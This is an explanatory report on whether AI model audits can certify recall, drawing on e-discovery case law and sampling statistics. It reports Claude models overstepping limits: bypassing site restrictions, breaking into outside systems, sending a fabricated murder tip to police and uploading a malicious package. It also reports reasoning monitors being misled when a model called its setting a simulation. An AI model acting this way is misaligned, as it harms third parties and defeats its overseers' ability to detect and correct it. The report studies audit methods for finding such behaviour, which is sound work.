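# Can concept-based interpretability support model audits with statistically defensible recall guarantees?

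## The question and the terms it needs

A model audit is a search through an AI model's recorded behaviour, or through its internals, for conduct that someone should know about. Auditors usually search transcripts, each the record of one conversation or of one run in which the model works through a task as an agent. A large developer can hold hundreds of millions of transcripts, too many for people to read, so auditors use software to select a small part for human review. The audit's value then depends on recall, the share of all the relevant items that the search has found. Lawyers who look for evidence in millions of company documents have spent two decades learning to estimate recall and to defend their estimates in court. It is not yet known whether AI auditors can do the same, or whether concept-based interpretability would help them. These methods extract human-readable patterns, such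 as "deception of the user", from a model's activations (the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text) or from the text itself.

### A search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes actions its Claude models took on real websites and servers during tests and use by its own staff. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get past the limits of a tool for fetching pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had "identified to date" had minimal real-world impact.

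According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a fabricated tip about an unsolved murder on July 18, while generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months later, on September 28, and told the police on October 7. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

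"To date" allows for cases that nobody has found yet. How many could remain depends on how the company searched and what it knows about its misses. Anthropic's September 9 assessment describes each stage of its search for a graver set of incidents, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. In July, the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of exercises in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. It relied on a search by AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts from exercises that also had internet access. Staff found these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and identified a fourth incident in them.

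Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to a second stage, where Claude reviewed them. Anthropic reported that the scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. We need a few terms to judge how strongly this result suggests that the scan was complete.

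### Counting what a search has missed

Suppose auditors search 100,000 transcripts. An instance is a transcript that meets their written definition of concerning behaviour. The flagged set is what the search selects for human review, and the unflagged pool is everything else.

| | Flagged set | Unflagged pool | Whole corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Other transcripts | 840 | 98,960 | 99,800 |
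| All transcripts | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Recall is 160 out of 200, or 80%. Precision, the share of flagged items that are instances, is 160 out of 1,000, or 16%. Prevalence, the share of all items in the corpus that are instances, is 0.2%. Elusion, the share of unflagged items that are instances, is 40 out of 99,000, or about 0.04%.

Auditors who read the whole flagged set know the 160 and the 840 but not the 40 missed instances, so they know neither the total number of instances nor the recall. Elusion can also mislead, since it is only 0.04% here even though the search missed a fifth of the instances. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) gives a starker example. If 1% of a corpus is relevant and an audit certifies that the missed items make up at most 0.5% of the corpus, the audit has shown only that recall is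 at least 50%.

To learn about the 40, the auditors can read transcripts drawn at random from the unflagged pool. Suppose they read 3,000 and find no instance, which would happen a little more than a quarter of the time with these numbers. Their best single estimate would then be that they missed nothing and recall is 100%, when it is actually 80%. A one-sided confidence bound is more useful because it gives the most instances they could have missed without the clean sample being surprising. At 95% confidence, the pool could still hold just under 100 instances, so the auditors can correctly state that recall is at least about 62%. A recall guarantee is a statement that recall is at least some value, made by a procedure that is wrong in at most a stated share of its uses, such as 5%.

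In Anthropic's September search, the unflagged pool contains the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first stage set aside, plus any of the other 9.2 million that Claude dismissed. If one in a hundred million of the transcripts set aside hid an incident, the search would have missed four or five, about as many as it found. The first stage probably did better than that, since a model can hardly break into an outside system without some public address appearing in its transcript. The second stage is less certain because it relied on a model's judgement. Finding the four known incidents again tests both stages together, but the sample is small. Even if the four were a random draw from all the incidents in the corpus, finding all four would show at 95% confidence only that the search catches at least 47% of incidents. They were not a random draw, because earlier searches had already found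 each of them, so they are likely to be among the easier incidents to find.

### What the lawyers had not seen

Lawyers faced the same problem earlier. In a US civil case, each side can require the other to hand over documents that bear on the dispute, and e-discovery is the part of this process that covers electronic files. *Evaluation of Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard, Baron and colleagues, 2010) describes a search of 18 million White House emails in the government's racketeering case against the tobacco companies. Hand-built queries returned 200,000 messages, which 25 people then took six months to review. In technology-assisted review (TAR), reviewers label some documents as relevant or not, a classifier learns from those labels and ranks the rest, and reviewers read on from the top of the ranking, often adding their new labels to the training data. To measure the result,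 they may keep a control set, which is a random sample that they label in advance and never use for training.

Long before TAR, Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested whether lawyers could tell how complete a search had been. The collection held just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, for the defence in a large corporate lawsuit. IBM's STAIRS software retrieved documents by the words in them. The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned these into queries. The lawyers graded the results and had the paralegals search again, often several times. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents, and a search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied it had found that many.

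The researchers then had to estimate how many relevant documents the lawyers had not seen. They picked out parts of the unretrieved collection that they expected to be rich in relevant documents and sampled at random within those parts. A confident estimate from the whole unretrieved collection would have required an unmanageably large random sample, because for most requests fewer than 2% of the documents in the database were relevant. The lawyers judged the samples without knowing that these documents came from outside their own searches. The researchers used the share judged relevant in each part to estimate how many relevant documents it contained.

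Recall averaged 20% over the 40 requests for which Blair and Maron calculated results, ranging from 2.8% to 78.7%. These figures are maximums because they don't count relevant documents outside the sampled parts. Blair and Maron said they might have found less than half of the documents the searches missed. If they had found exactly half, a search with a measured recall of 20% would have had a true recall of 11%.

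The lawyers did not notice the missing documents because they saw only the ones the searches returned, and on average 79% of those were relevant. The researchers found only weak evidence that the lawyers had mistaken precision for recall. Precision was somewhat higher (85.4%) where the lawyers had accepted the first set of results, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ignorance of the subject does not explain the oversight either, since these lawyers had worked on the lawsuit from the start. In a small trial on five requests, a lawyer who ran the searches in person reached an average recall of 15.2%, against 10.7% for the paralegal, but this difference was not significant either.

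The more basic problem was that people used different words for the same thing. The lawyers wanted everything about a certain accident, and the paralegals searched for "accident" together with the relevant names. Critics had called the event an accident, but people who were involved in it, and perhaps to blame, tended to write of an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting opened with the remark that everyone knew why they were there. In another search, the researchers spent more than 40 hours at the terminal following a single technical matter through five different names, and stopped only because they ran out of time.

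This was one lawsuit, with two lawyers and software that matched words, so the 20% figure shouldn't be applied to a modern search. The cause of the error is still relevant, though. The lawyers judged completeness from the documents they had retrieved, and the ones they missed were worded differently. Anthropic's September assessment contains a close parallel. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or egregious recklessness, and found that they would have missed the most worrying incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model's reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, and the monitors treated that description as true. They caught the other incidents.

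### Searching by concept

When wording varies, one remedy is to search for the underlying idea. E-discovery vendors have long sold "concept searching" as a way to do this, but Oard and colleagues found that the label covered techniques ranging from thesauri and document clustering to wildcards and spelling correction, and that their behaviour was often poorly understood. This report uses the narrower term "concept-discovery tool" for any method that proposes concepts without the user specifying what to look for. Some of these tools cluster transcripts by similarity, and some have a language model summarise transcripts and then group the summaries. Others use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that represents a model's activations as a few active features out of many, each of which may match a concept.

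A tool that grouped transcripts by what happened in them could show auditors kinds of dangerous conduct they had not thought to look for. A scan for break-ins finds only break-ins, and few people listing dangerous conduct would have thought of false tips to a murder inquiry. Such a tool might have grouped those tips under "submits invented information to an authority". It would not by itself establish how many cases remain in the unflagged pool. In the September assessment, Anthropic used interpretability differently. It examined activations in transcripts it had already found, and reported weak signs that some of what Mythos 5 wrote was inconsistent with, or more confident than, its internal state.

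### Many, most and rarely

Writers describing audits easily confuse three claims. One is that the audit found many instances. This claim concerns only the flagged set. The audit in the table would have found the same 160 instances whether the unflagged pool held 40 more or 4,000 more, but with 4,000 its recall would be under 4%.

The claim that an audit found most instances in a corpus is a claim about recall. Recall depends on how many instances remain in the unflagged pool, and it has a meaning only once the auditors have fixed the corpus and the definition of an instance. If the definition changes from "broke into a real system" to "submitted a form it should not have", the same search over the same transcripts has a different recall. Recall is undefined when the corpus contains no instances, because it is then zero divided by zero. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*,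 a post of August 31, describes a search where this may apply. The company ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations. Among the evaluations run inside its own sandbox tooling, it found no example of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. If there were none to find, an auditor could not report recall but could still support an upper limit on the number missed.

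The claim that a model rarely behaves this way covers situations that may not resemble the corpus. The four incidents in the September assessment comprised seven runs out of some 481 million transcripts. But when Anthropic rebuilt the circumstances of the Mythos 5 incident as a test, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. An auditor who found all nine would have perfect recall, even though the model misbehaved in about a fifth of its runs. Such runs were rare among the 481 million transcripts largely because few of those transcripts put a model in a comparable situation.

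A recall guarantee is a claim that an audit found most of what it was looking for, and people disagree about how much an audit needs one. Some follow the courts and argue that a reasonable, documented search is enough. Statisticians answer that only a random sample that includes unflagged transcripts can certify recall. Advocates of concept discovery argue that the worst misses are kinds of behaviour nobody thought to look for, and that tools that propose concepts automatically are the best hope of finding them. Others doubt that counting transcripts can settle a safety claim, because a model's past behaviour may not show what it would do in new conditions.

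## The view that a reasonable and documented search is enough

US judges ask whether a party's search for documents was reasonable given its cost and what was at stake, and they let the other side challenge it. They do not require the party to find every relevant document, and no rule sets a minimum recall. Someone who took the same view of model audits would expect a developer to record what it searched and how, check a sample of what the search set aside, and answer objections from outsiders, but would not require it to certify that recall exceeded a stated figure.

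### What a lawyer certifies

Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every response to a request for documents. The signature certifies that the lawyer believes, after "a reasonable inquiry", that the response follows the rules, has no improper purpose and is neither unreasonable nor unduly burdensome. The drafting committee's 1983 notes, quoted in *The Implications of Rule 26(g) on the Use of Technology-Assisted Review* (Schieneman and Gricks, 2013), leave the court to decide what is reasonable in all the circumstances. The test is objective, so good intentions are not enough, and a court must sanction anyone who certifies wrongly without substantial justification. The rule's words "complete and correct" apply to the initial disclosures, in which each party lists the evidence it may use itself, not to responses to document requests.

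A second principle, proportionality, limits how much effort a party must make. A judge must curb a search whose burden or expense outweighs its likely benefit. The judge considers the money in dispute, the parties' resources, the importance of the issues and how much the documents would help to resolve them. A level of recall that is adequate in a small contract dispute can therefore be inadequate in a case about a dangerous drug.

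A fixed minimum recall would be hard to justify under this standard. No method finds everything, and nobody knows at the start how many relevant documents exist or what it will cost to find them. A single percentage also gives every missed document the same weight, even though one might decide the case and another might be a duplicate newsletter.

### The first approvals

Andrew Peck (2012), a federal magistrate judge in New York, appears to have been the first judge to approve TAR, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. Five women were suing an advertising group and its public relations subsidiary, MSL, for sex discrimination. Both sides accepted that MSL could use TAR on about three million emails but disagreed about how.

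MSL's senior lawyers were to train the software on a random sample of 2,399 emails, on documents they picked by judgement and on the top results of keyword searches, including some that the plaintiffs suggested. They would then refine it over seven rounds, each time reading at least 500 documents from different "concept clusters", or groups of similar documents, to see whether the software was still finding new relevant ones. Finally, they would read 2,399 documents drawn at random from those the software had rejected. The plaintiffs would see every document the lawyers read, relevant or not, unless it was legally privileged. The first approved protocol thus used concept clusters to spread the reading across subjects and a random sample as the final check.

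MSL wanted to review and produce only the 40,000 top-ranked documents, at an estimated $5 each. Peck called this a "pig in a poke" and rejected it because nobody yet knew how many relevant documents would rank below that cutoff. The plaintiffs complained that the protocol set no limit on the number of relevant documents the final sample could contain. Peck thought it was too early to set one. He wrote that a single "hot" document in that sample might mean retraining the software, while several that added nothing to the case might not matter. He also dismissed the argument that MSL's lawyers had to certify a complete production, because no lawyer using any method could honestly do so with more than three million emails.

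Peck therefore approved the search before anyone had a recall figure. The final sample could have exposed a gross failure, but it was too small to show that few relevant emails remained. Even if the sample had contained none, the 95% upper confidence bound would have been about 3,700 relevant emails among the nearly three million rejected.

Two months later, a Virginia state court accepted a numerical target in *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation*. According to Schieneman and Gricks, the defendants asked to use TAR on roughly 1.3 million documents and proposed a recall of 75%, which they would estimate by sampling both the documents they produced and those the software had classed as irrelevant. The target was higher than the 20% recall that Blair and Maron had measured for keyword searching and the roughly 60% that human reviewers had reached in a later study. The court let the other side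 object afterwards if the production proved deficient.

In *Kleen Products v. Packaging Corporation of America*, an antitrust case in Chicago, the plaintiffs wanted the defendants to use TAR instead of keywords. The court did not order this, and by then the defendants had spent more than $1 million on keyword searching. On the separate question of whose files to search, the court wrote in its September 2012 opinion that the choice was "more than a mathematical count".

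In the *Biomet* litigation over hip implants, the court accepted a document search without calculating its recall. Biomet had used keywords and removed duplicates to cut 19.5 million documents to 2.5 million, and had applied TAR only to those. The plaintiffs asked it to start again with TAR on the whole collection. In April 2013 the judge refused to order this, because the work would cost Biomet at least a million dollars and Biomet's tests suggested that it would find a "comparatively modest number" of further documents.

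Schieneman and Gricks calculated that the keyword step had kept about 61% of the relevant documents. Biomet's samples implied that 374,400 documents in the whole collection were relevant (1.92%), as were 146,640 of the 15.6 million documents the keywords had rejected (0.94%). The 61% estimate is rough, because the true figure could be anywhere from about 22% to 82% if both percentages were off by their full stated margins in opposite directions. Another of Biomet's samples implied that the reduced set held over 410,000 relevant documents, more than the estimate for the entire collection. Grossman and Cormack (2020) add in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* that the final recall must have been substantially lower than the keyword figure, since TAR and the human reviewers would have missed more relevant documents.

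### From permission to settled practice

Peck (2015), in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A.*, called it "black letter law" that courts would permit technology-assisted review (TAR) when the producing party wanted it. Peck added that nobody should hold TAR to a higher standard than keyword search or manual review, because parties would then avoid it for fear of spending more on arguing about the software than it saved them.

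The two mining companies had negotiated their own protocol, and their covering letter included no target recall. Rio Tinto's lawyers would train the software until they were satisfied with its precision and recall. They would then sample the documents it had classed as irrelevant, and stop if the errors they found were "within the margin of error". If that meant the two-point margin the protocol used elsewhere, the search could pass with 20,000 relevant documents among a million rejected ones.

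A reasonable search also does not have to use the best method available. In *Hyles v. City of New York*, another discrimination case, Peck (2016) declined to make the city use TAR instead of the keywords it preferred. The plaintiff had argued that TAR would be cheaper and more efficient. According to *A Responding Party Cannot be Forced to Use Technology Assisted Review* (2016), the city objected to the cost and doubted that the two sides could work together well enough to train the software. Peck wrote that he would have liked the city to use TAR, and that refusing to use it might one day be unreasonable. A commentator at ComplexDiscovery thought an English court would have ordered the city to use TAR.

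The English High Court had approved TAR in February of that year in *Pyrrho Investments v MWB Property*, where the parties had agreed to use it. Grossman and Cormack list the decision alongside similar ones from Ireland and Australia.

### The *Broiler Chicken* protocol

These decisions left open how a party should test its finished search. Gilbert (2018) gave a detailed answer in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a price-fixing case against chicken producers. Maura Grossman, of Grossman and Cormack, signed the order of January 3, 2018 that contains the protocol. She was the special master, an expert whom the court appoints to manage part of a case.

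Once a party believes it has found substantially all the relevant documents, it divides the collection into three pools: documents that reviewers marked relevant, documents that reviewers marked irrelevant, and documents that the software excluded and nobody read. The first two pools make up the flagged set, and the third is the unflagged pool. The party draws 500 documents at random from each flagged pool and 2,000 from the unflagged pool. If people read the whole collection without TAR, there is no unflagged pool, and the party draws 2,500 from the documents they marked irrelevant.

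The party then mixes the 3,000 documents and gives them to a lawyer who knows the case. The lawyer, who may have worked on the original review, must label each document without knowing which pool it came from or how anyone labelled it before. To estimate the number of relevant documents in each pool, the party multiplies the share marked relevant in that pool's sample by the pool's size. The following numbers are invented, for a collection of one million documents.

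| Pool | Documents | Sample | Marked relevant in the blind check | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked relevant | 100,000 | 500 | 450 | 90,000 |
| Reviewers marked irrelevant | 200,000 | 500 | 25 | 10,000 |
| Software excluded, unread | 700,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 14,000 |

Estimated recall is 90,000 divided by 114,000, or 79%. The first sample is used to exclude the 10,000 documents that the reviewers had wrongly counted as relevant. Each relevant document in the last sample represents 350 in the pool, so if the lawyer had marked 60 as relevant instead of 40, the estimate would have fallen to 74%.

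The party gives its opponent and the special master a table of all 3,000 decisions, the recall estimate, and copies of the relevant documents it had missed, except privileged ones. The two sides then discuss whether the review is substantially complete, and the special master decides if they cannot agree. If many significant relevant documents remain, the party must resume the review and repeat the test as needed. (Repeated testing brings a statistical problem of its own.)

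The order describes a recall estimate of 70% to 80% as "consistent with, but not the sole indicator of," an adequate review. The parties must also consider how new and how important the missed documents are, so a review can be adequate with a somewhat lower estimate or inadequate with a higher one. The order requires a single estimate with no confidence bound, so the result is not a recall guarantee.

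The protocol also assumes that the collection is complete. Documents already filtered out by keyword are in none of the three pools, so losing them does not lower the recall estimate. Anthropic's July search failed at this stage, and no sample of the transcripts it scanned could have revealed the fourth incident. Grossman and Cormack's 2020 version of the protocol adds a pool for documents filtered out by keyword, with a sample of 1,600.

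Opponents can also make a party search further. Later in the same litigation, Gilbert refused to excuse one defendant, the data company Agri Stats, from searching its staff's files as consumers' lawyers had proposed.

### The dispute over a single recall figure

Lawyers disagree about how much weight to give a recall estimate. Schieneman and Gricks read Rule 26(g) as imposing two duties, to search reasonably and to inquire reasonably into whether the search worked. They argue that a party using TAR can meet the second duty only by sampling. Recall is the right measure because, unlike elusion, it shows the court what share of the relevant documents the other side will receive.

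Schieneman and Gricks set no minimum recall, however. They hold that a party should be able to show that finding more would cost more than the additional documents are worth. Proportionality also governs how precisely recall must be measured. Estimating recall directly to within two percentage points, at 99% confidence, takes a random sample of about 4,200 relevant documents. To collect them, lawyers would have to read about 42,000 documents if 10% of the collection is relevant, and nearly 420,000 if 1% is. Schieneman and Gricks therefore accept less direct estimates that need smaller samples.

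Grossman and Cormack criticised this article soon after it appeared, and their 2020 chapter cites it among the sources of misconceptions about running and validating TAR. They call a figure of 70% recall "meaningless in isolation", partly because it may describe only one stage of a search. If keywords, software and human reviewers each find 70% of the relevant documents that reach them, the whole process finds 34%. At 85% per stage, it finds 61%. Similarly, if a model audit uses an automatic filter that passes on 90% of the incidents and a model that identifies 80% of those it reads, the audit's recall is 72%.

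A recall figure also depends on who labels the sample. Two competent teams typically agree on no more than about 70% of the documents that either one marks relevant. A recall estimate near 70% against independent labels may therefore be about as good as a single unaided reviewer can achieve. A party could report 100% by checking its review against its own earlier labels.

Grossman and Cormack's most important objection for model audits is that a review is deficient, whatever its recall, if it systematically excludes certain kinds of important documents. Most of the relevant documents in a case, perhaps 70% or more, resemble one another and may matter little, while a few may be quite different and very important. Grossman and Cormack therefore recommend searching the rejected documents for unusual examples, in addition to sampling at random.

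A search with high recall can also produce a poor result by returning too many irrelevant documents. In the *Domestic Airline Travel* antitrust litigation (2018), one defendant's production had a recall of 97% but a precision of only 17%. The plaintiffs received 3.5 million documents and had to find the roughly 600,000 relevant ones among them. The defendant's earlier figures, from a control set, had suggested a much smaller share of irrelevant documents than the plaintiffs eventually received.

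These arguments count against relying on one number, but they don't justify skipping the measurement. Grossman and Cormack recommend that every review end with a blind check of random samples, including samples of what it excluded. They also recommend testing a tool on past reviews before relying on it. They compare this to surgery, where a hospital should use procedures that have worked for similar patients and still examine each patient afterwards.

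At least one court has required such a check after an ordinary keyword search. The judge in *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc* (2018) ordered a random sample of the documents that the search terms had not matched. He said that parties and their lawyers sometimes "would rather not know" what they have missed.

None of these decisions concerned review by generative AI. The *Broiler Chicken* test could be used with it unchanged, because the calculation needs only the pools and the blind labels and applies equally to human review. Peck's principle that TAR should face no higher standard than older methods would presumably extend to language models. Courts' acceptance of TAR is less clearly relevant to concept discovery, because the methods that did well in the studies they relied on either learned from lawyers' decisions or followed rules written by experts. Grossman and Cormack warn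 buyers not to confuse concept clustering with TAR, and say nobody has established that the unsupervised methods some vendors sell as TAR are effective.

Parties still negotiate search protocols. In litigation over GLP-1 drugs, the Eastern District of Pennsylvania ordered the parties to work out together how to search, whether by keywords or TAR. The two sides in *In re Zelis Repricing Antitrust Litigation* (2026) met in May and June 2026 to discuss a protocol for electronic documents, but still sent the court competing versions.

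### Which conditions a model audit shares

In these cases, judges approved a process or a proposed target, which is weak evidence that 75% is a safe level of recall or that any of the searches reached it. They could tolerate an imperfect search because they knew that an opponent with a reason to find its faults would examine the result. When the US tax authority feared that a TAR search would be incomplete, the Tax Court told it in 2014 to come back if it could support that belief once it had the documents.

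Even a determined opponent can miss a gap in the documents the other side produces. Schieneman and Gricks cite a 2007 case in which Wingnut Films learned by luck that the studio New Line had failed to produce certain documents. New Line's lawyers had been dismissing Wingnut's concerns as "paranoia".

In a model audit, the developer usually holds the transcripts, runs the search and reports the result. The people a model has harmed may not know that a model was involved. The Philadelphia police didn't know until Anthropic told them. An outside evaluator can put some of the pressure on a developer that a litigant would, since just preparing material for METR led Anthropic's staff to discover the fourth break-in. An evaluator would be closer to a litigant's position if it could draw its own samples from the unflagged pool and publish what it found.

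Evaluators would also need access to the labels. Litigants have fought over such access, and courts have split on whether a party must share the documents it used to train its software. Weiner and Backhouse (2019) link the attention the *Broiler Chicken* order received to the sensitivity of disclosing irrelevant documents and the decisions made about them. Developers have comparable reasons to withhold transcripts, which may contain users' private conversations or details of security flaws. Peck's 2015 opinion suggests a partial workaround, in which an opponent who cannot inspect the training documents can still ask for an estimate of recall at the end, look for gaps in what it received and check samples of what the search rejected.

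Litigation also has a judge, who can order more work and punish a false certificate. Peck told MSL that he might require "another round or two or five or 500" if the software had not stabilised after the seventh round. No one has that role in a voluntary audit unless the developer agrees to it by contract or a regulator imposes it. In a lawsuit, the opponent writes the document requests, which determine what counts as relevant. A developer that writes its own definition of concerning behaviour can raise its recall by covering only the cases its search finds easily.

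Relevant documents are also usually far more common in legal collections than break-ins were in Anthropic's transcripts. Schieneman and Gricks put the usual prevalence in a legal collection at 5% to 10%, though it can be much lower. At the usual levels, a party that misses a quarter of the relevant documents has often produced others that establish the same facts, and witnesses can fill some of the gaps. A *Broiler Chicken* sample of 2,000 from the unflagged transcripts would almost certainly contain no break-ins, even if the search had missed several, any of which could matter on its own.

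Proportionality would still be useful to auditors, provided they weigh the stakes as well as the cost. A developer might reasonably accept modest recall for rude replies and search much harder for break-ins. Peck's rule of thumb about a "hot" document also applies, since a single serious incident outside the flagged set is a reason to reopen the search, as Anthropic did after the fourth incident.

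Without the remaining safeguards, only the developer judges whether its audit is reasonable. It could adopt most of them now by fixing the definition and the pools in advance, having an outsider label the samples blind, and giving an evaluator the full table of decisions and the right to demand another round.

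## The view that only a random sample can certify recall

Statisticians who study large searches argue that only random sampling can show what share of the instances a search found. Good records and a determined opponent can expose a poor search, but neither can establish that share. On this view, an auditor must label a random sample that includes unflagged items. The argument starts from a proof that labels from inside the flagged set cannot replace that sample.

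### Why flagged items cannot reveal the misses

In July 2026, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved that labels from the flagged set put no useful upper limit on the number of missed instances. Their result applies to an auditor who has the text of every transcript, knows which ones the search flagged, and has correct labels for the whole flagged set. The auditor's method for calculating the limit must be right at least 95% of the time, whatever the unflagged transcripts contain.

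If every unflagged transcript were instead an instance, the auditor would have seen the same data, so the procedure would give the same limit. But the number of misses would then equal the size of the unflagged pool. The procedure has to be right in this case too, so at least 95% of the time its limit must be no smaller than that size, which the auditor knew before labelling anything.

In the earlier example, a search of 100,000 transcripts flagged 1,000 and found 160 of the 200 instances. From the flagged labels alone, the auditors can guarantee only that recall is at least 160 out of 99,160, or 0.16%, because all 99,000 unflagged transcripts could be instances. Rereading the flagged transcripts would not improve this figure.

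The proof concerns guarantees that hold whatever the unflagged pool contains. An auditor who assumes something about the pool can conclude more. Capture-recapture, for example, compares two searches. If each finds 100 instances and they have 80 in common, the second search found 80% of what the first one did. If it also found 80% of all instances, there are 125 in total.

That step assumes the two searches are independent, which Webber calls unrealistic in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012). Two searches that both depend on wording will miss the same euphemisms, so the estimated total will be too low. Another method fits a curve to how quickly relevant documents become rarer further down a ranking. Webber writes that extending such a curve from the first hundred documents to the millionth "requires some courage". These methods give tighter estimates than sampling, but the estimates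 are reliable only if the methods' assumptions hold.

### What a clean sample shows

Random sampling avoids the problem because relabelling the unflagged pool would change what the auditor sees. If every unflagged transcript were an instance, the first one the auditor drew would be an instance.

If a share p of the unflagged pool consists of instances, the chance that n random draws contain none of them is (1 − p)^n. The auditor wants the largest p for which this chance is at least α, the error rate the auditor accepts. That p is 1 − α^(1/n), or 0.99% with 300 draws and an α of 5%. At this α, the "rule of three" approximates the formula as 3/n, here 1%, because the natural logarithm of 1/α, or 20, is almost exactly 3.

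If the sample contains some instances, the auditor finds the largest p at which the probability of drawing that many or fewer is at least α. Software can compute this p exactly for the binomial distribution, which treats each draw as independent. But auditors sampling a fixed corpus don't draw the same transcript twice, so the correct distribution is the hypergeometric, which accounts for the pool shrinking with each draw. The difference is usually small. For a clean sample of 3,000 from the 99,000 unflagged transcripts, the upper bound is 98 misses with the binomial and 97 with the hypergeometric.

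The table gives the hypergeometric results for that pool at 95% confidence, with 160 verified instances in the flagged set.

| Instances in the sample of 3,000 | Most instances the pool could hold | Guaranteed recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 | 62% |
| 1 | 154 | 51% |
| 2 | 205 | 44% |

The true recall is 80%. Since 40 instances remain in the pool, a sample of this size contains 1.2 of them on average, so the auditors would have to report 51% or lower more often than they could report 62%. A low guaranteed recall is therefore weak evidence that a search was poor, because the sample may only have been small.

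### Four ways to estimate recall

Legal searchers have used several sampling methods, which differ in where they sample and in what they treat as already known.

| Method | Where the random sample comes from | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The whole corpus | Instances in the sample that the search found ÷ all instances in the sample |
| Elusion | The unflagged pool | Verified finds ÷ (verified finds + sample elusion × size of the pool) |
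| Two-pool | The flagged set and the unflagged pool, separately | Estimated instances in the flagged set ÷ estimated instances in both |
| Countdown | The whole corpus, before the search | Instances found ÷ (sample prevalence × size of the corpus) |

The direct method, which estimates recall from a single random sample, is the simplest to defend. *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* (Dimm, 2017) gives an example in which reviewers draw documents at random until they have 400 relevant ones, of which the search had found 300. The recall estimate is 75%, with an exact 95% interval from 70.5% to 79.2%. Because found and missed documents come from the same sample, a reviewer who is too strict or too lenient affects both counts alike.

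The weakness is the amount of labeling. Reviewers must find about 400 instances, which means labeling about 400 divided by the prevalence, or 40,000 documents at 1%. They could not do this in the example corpus, because it holds only 200 instances.

Dimm's remedy is to test in planned stages. To tell whether recall is above or below about 75%, reviewers first collect 25 relevant documents. They accept the search if it found at least 24 of them, reject it if it found 14 or fewer, and otherwise continue to 50, 100, 200 and finally 400. Dimm set the limits so that the whole procedure accepts a search with recall under 70%, or rejects one with recall over 80%, at most 2.5% of the time. Testing a search with 90% recall takes about 50 relevant documents on average.

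A control set is the direct method with the labelling done in advance. It is convenient for tracking a search's progress, but the labels can go out of date because reviewers' idea of what counts as relevant usually changes as they read (e-Discovery Team's legal-search blog post *Introducing “ei-Recall”*, 2015). Teams are also tempted to stop when the control set shows the recall they want. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) demonstrates that stopping then biases the estimate upwards.

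Elusion sampling draws its whole sample from the items the search rejected, where any misses must be. e-Discovery Team proposes a method called ei-Recall, which gives a range for recall. The low end is the number of verified finds divided by the sum of that number and the most misses that an exact binomial interval allows. The high end uses the fewest misses instead. Reviewers must verify every find, because false positives would inflate the result.

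The post also suggests that reviewers may leave the lowest-ranked documents, perhaps the bottom quarter, out of the pool they sample, because a mistake there is very unlikely. The relabelling argument applies to that quarter just as it does to a whole unflagged pool. Since none of the sampled documents come from that quarter, the sample can't limit how many misses it might contain. Leaving it out would be especially risky in a model audit, because a classifier trained on known misconduct may rank unfamiliar misconduct near the bottom.

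Some parties use a pass-or-fail version that needs fewer labels, accepting the search only if a sample of unflagged documents contains nothing relevant. Dimm calculates that ruling out recall below 70% with this test takes about 12/prevalence labels, instead of 400/prevalence. But the test fails most good searches. By Dimm's formula, a search with 80% recall passes only about 9% of the time, and a search needs recall above 94% to be more likely to pass than fail. A single borderline document can also decide the result. A reviewer who has just read hundreds of irrelevant documents may easily mark it irrelevant too, an error that can only favour the search.

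If the flagged set is too large to verify in full, auditors have to sample it as well, using the two-pool method. The *Broiler Chicken* protocol is a version of this method that splits the flagged set according to the reviewers' decisions. To get a guarantee instead of an estimate, the auditors combine a lower bound on the instances in the flagged set with an upper bound on those in the unflagged pool, and divide the permitted error between the two bounds.

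Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari work through an example in which a search flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. A random sample of 500 flagged sentences contains 100 relevant ones, so the flagged set holds at least 4,983 relevant sentences at 97.5% confidence. A sample of 300 unflagged sentences contains none, so the unflagged set holds at most 853 relevant sentences at the same confidence. Recall is therefore at least 85.3%, at 95% confidence overall. One relevant sentence among the 300 would raise the limit on misses to 1,287 and lower guaranteed recall to 79%, and two would lower it to 75%.

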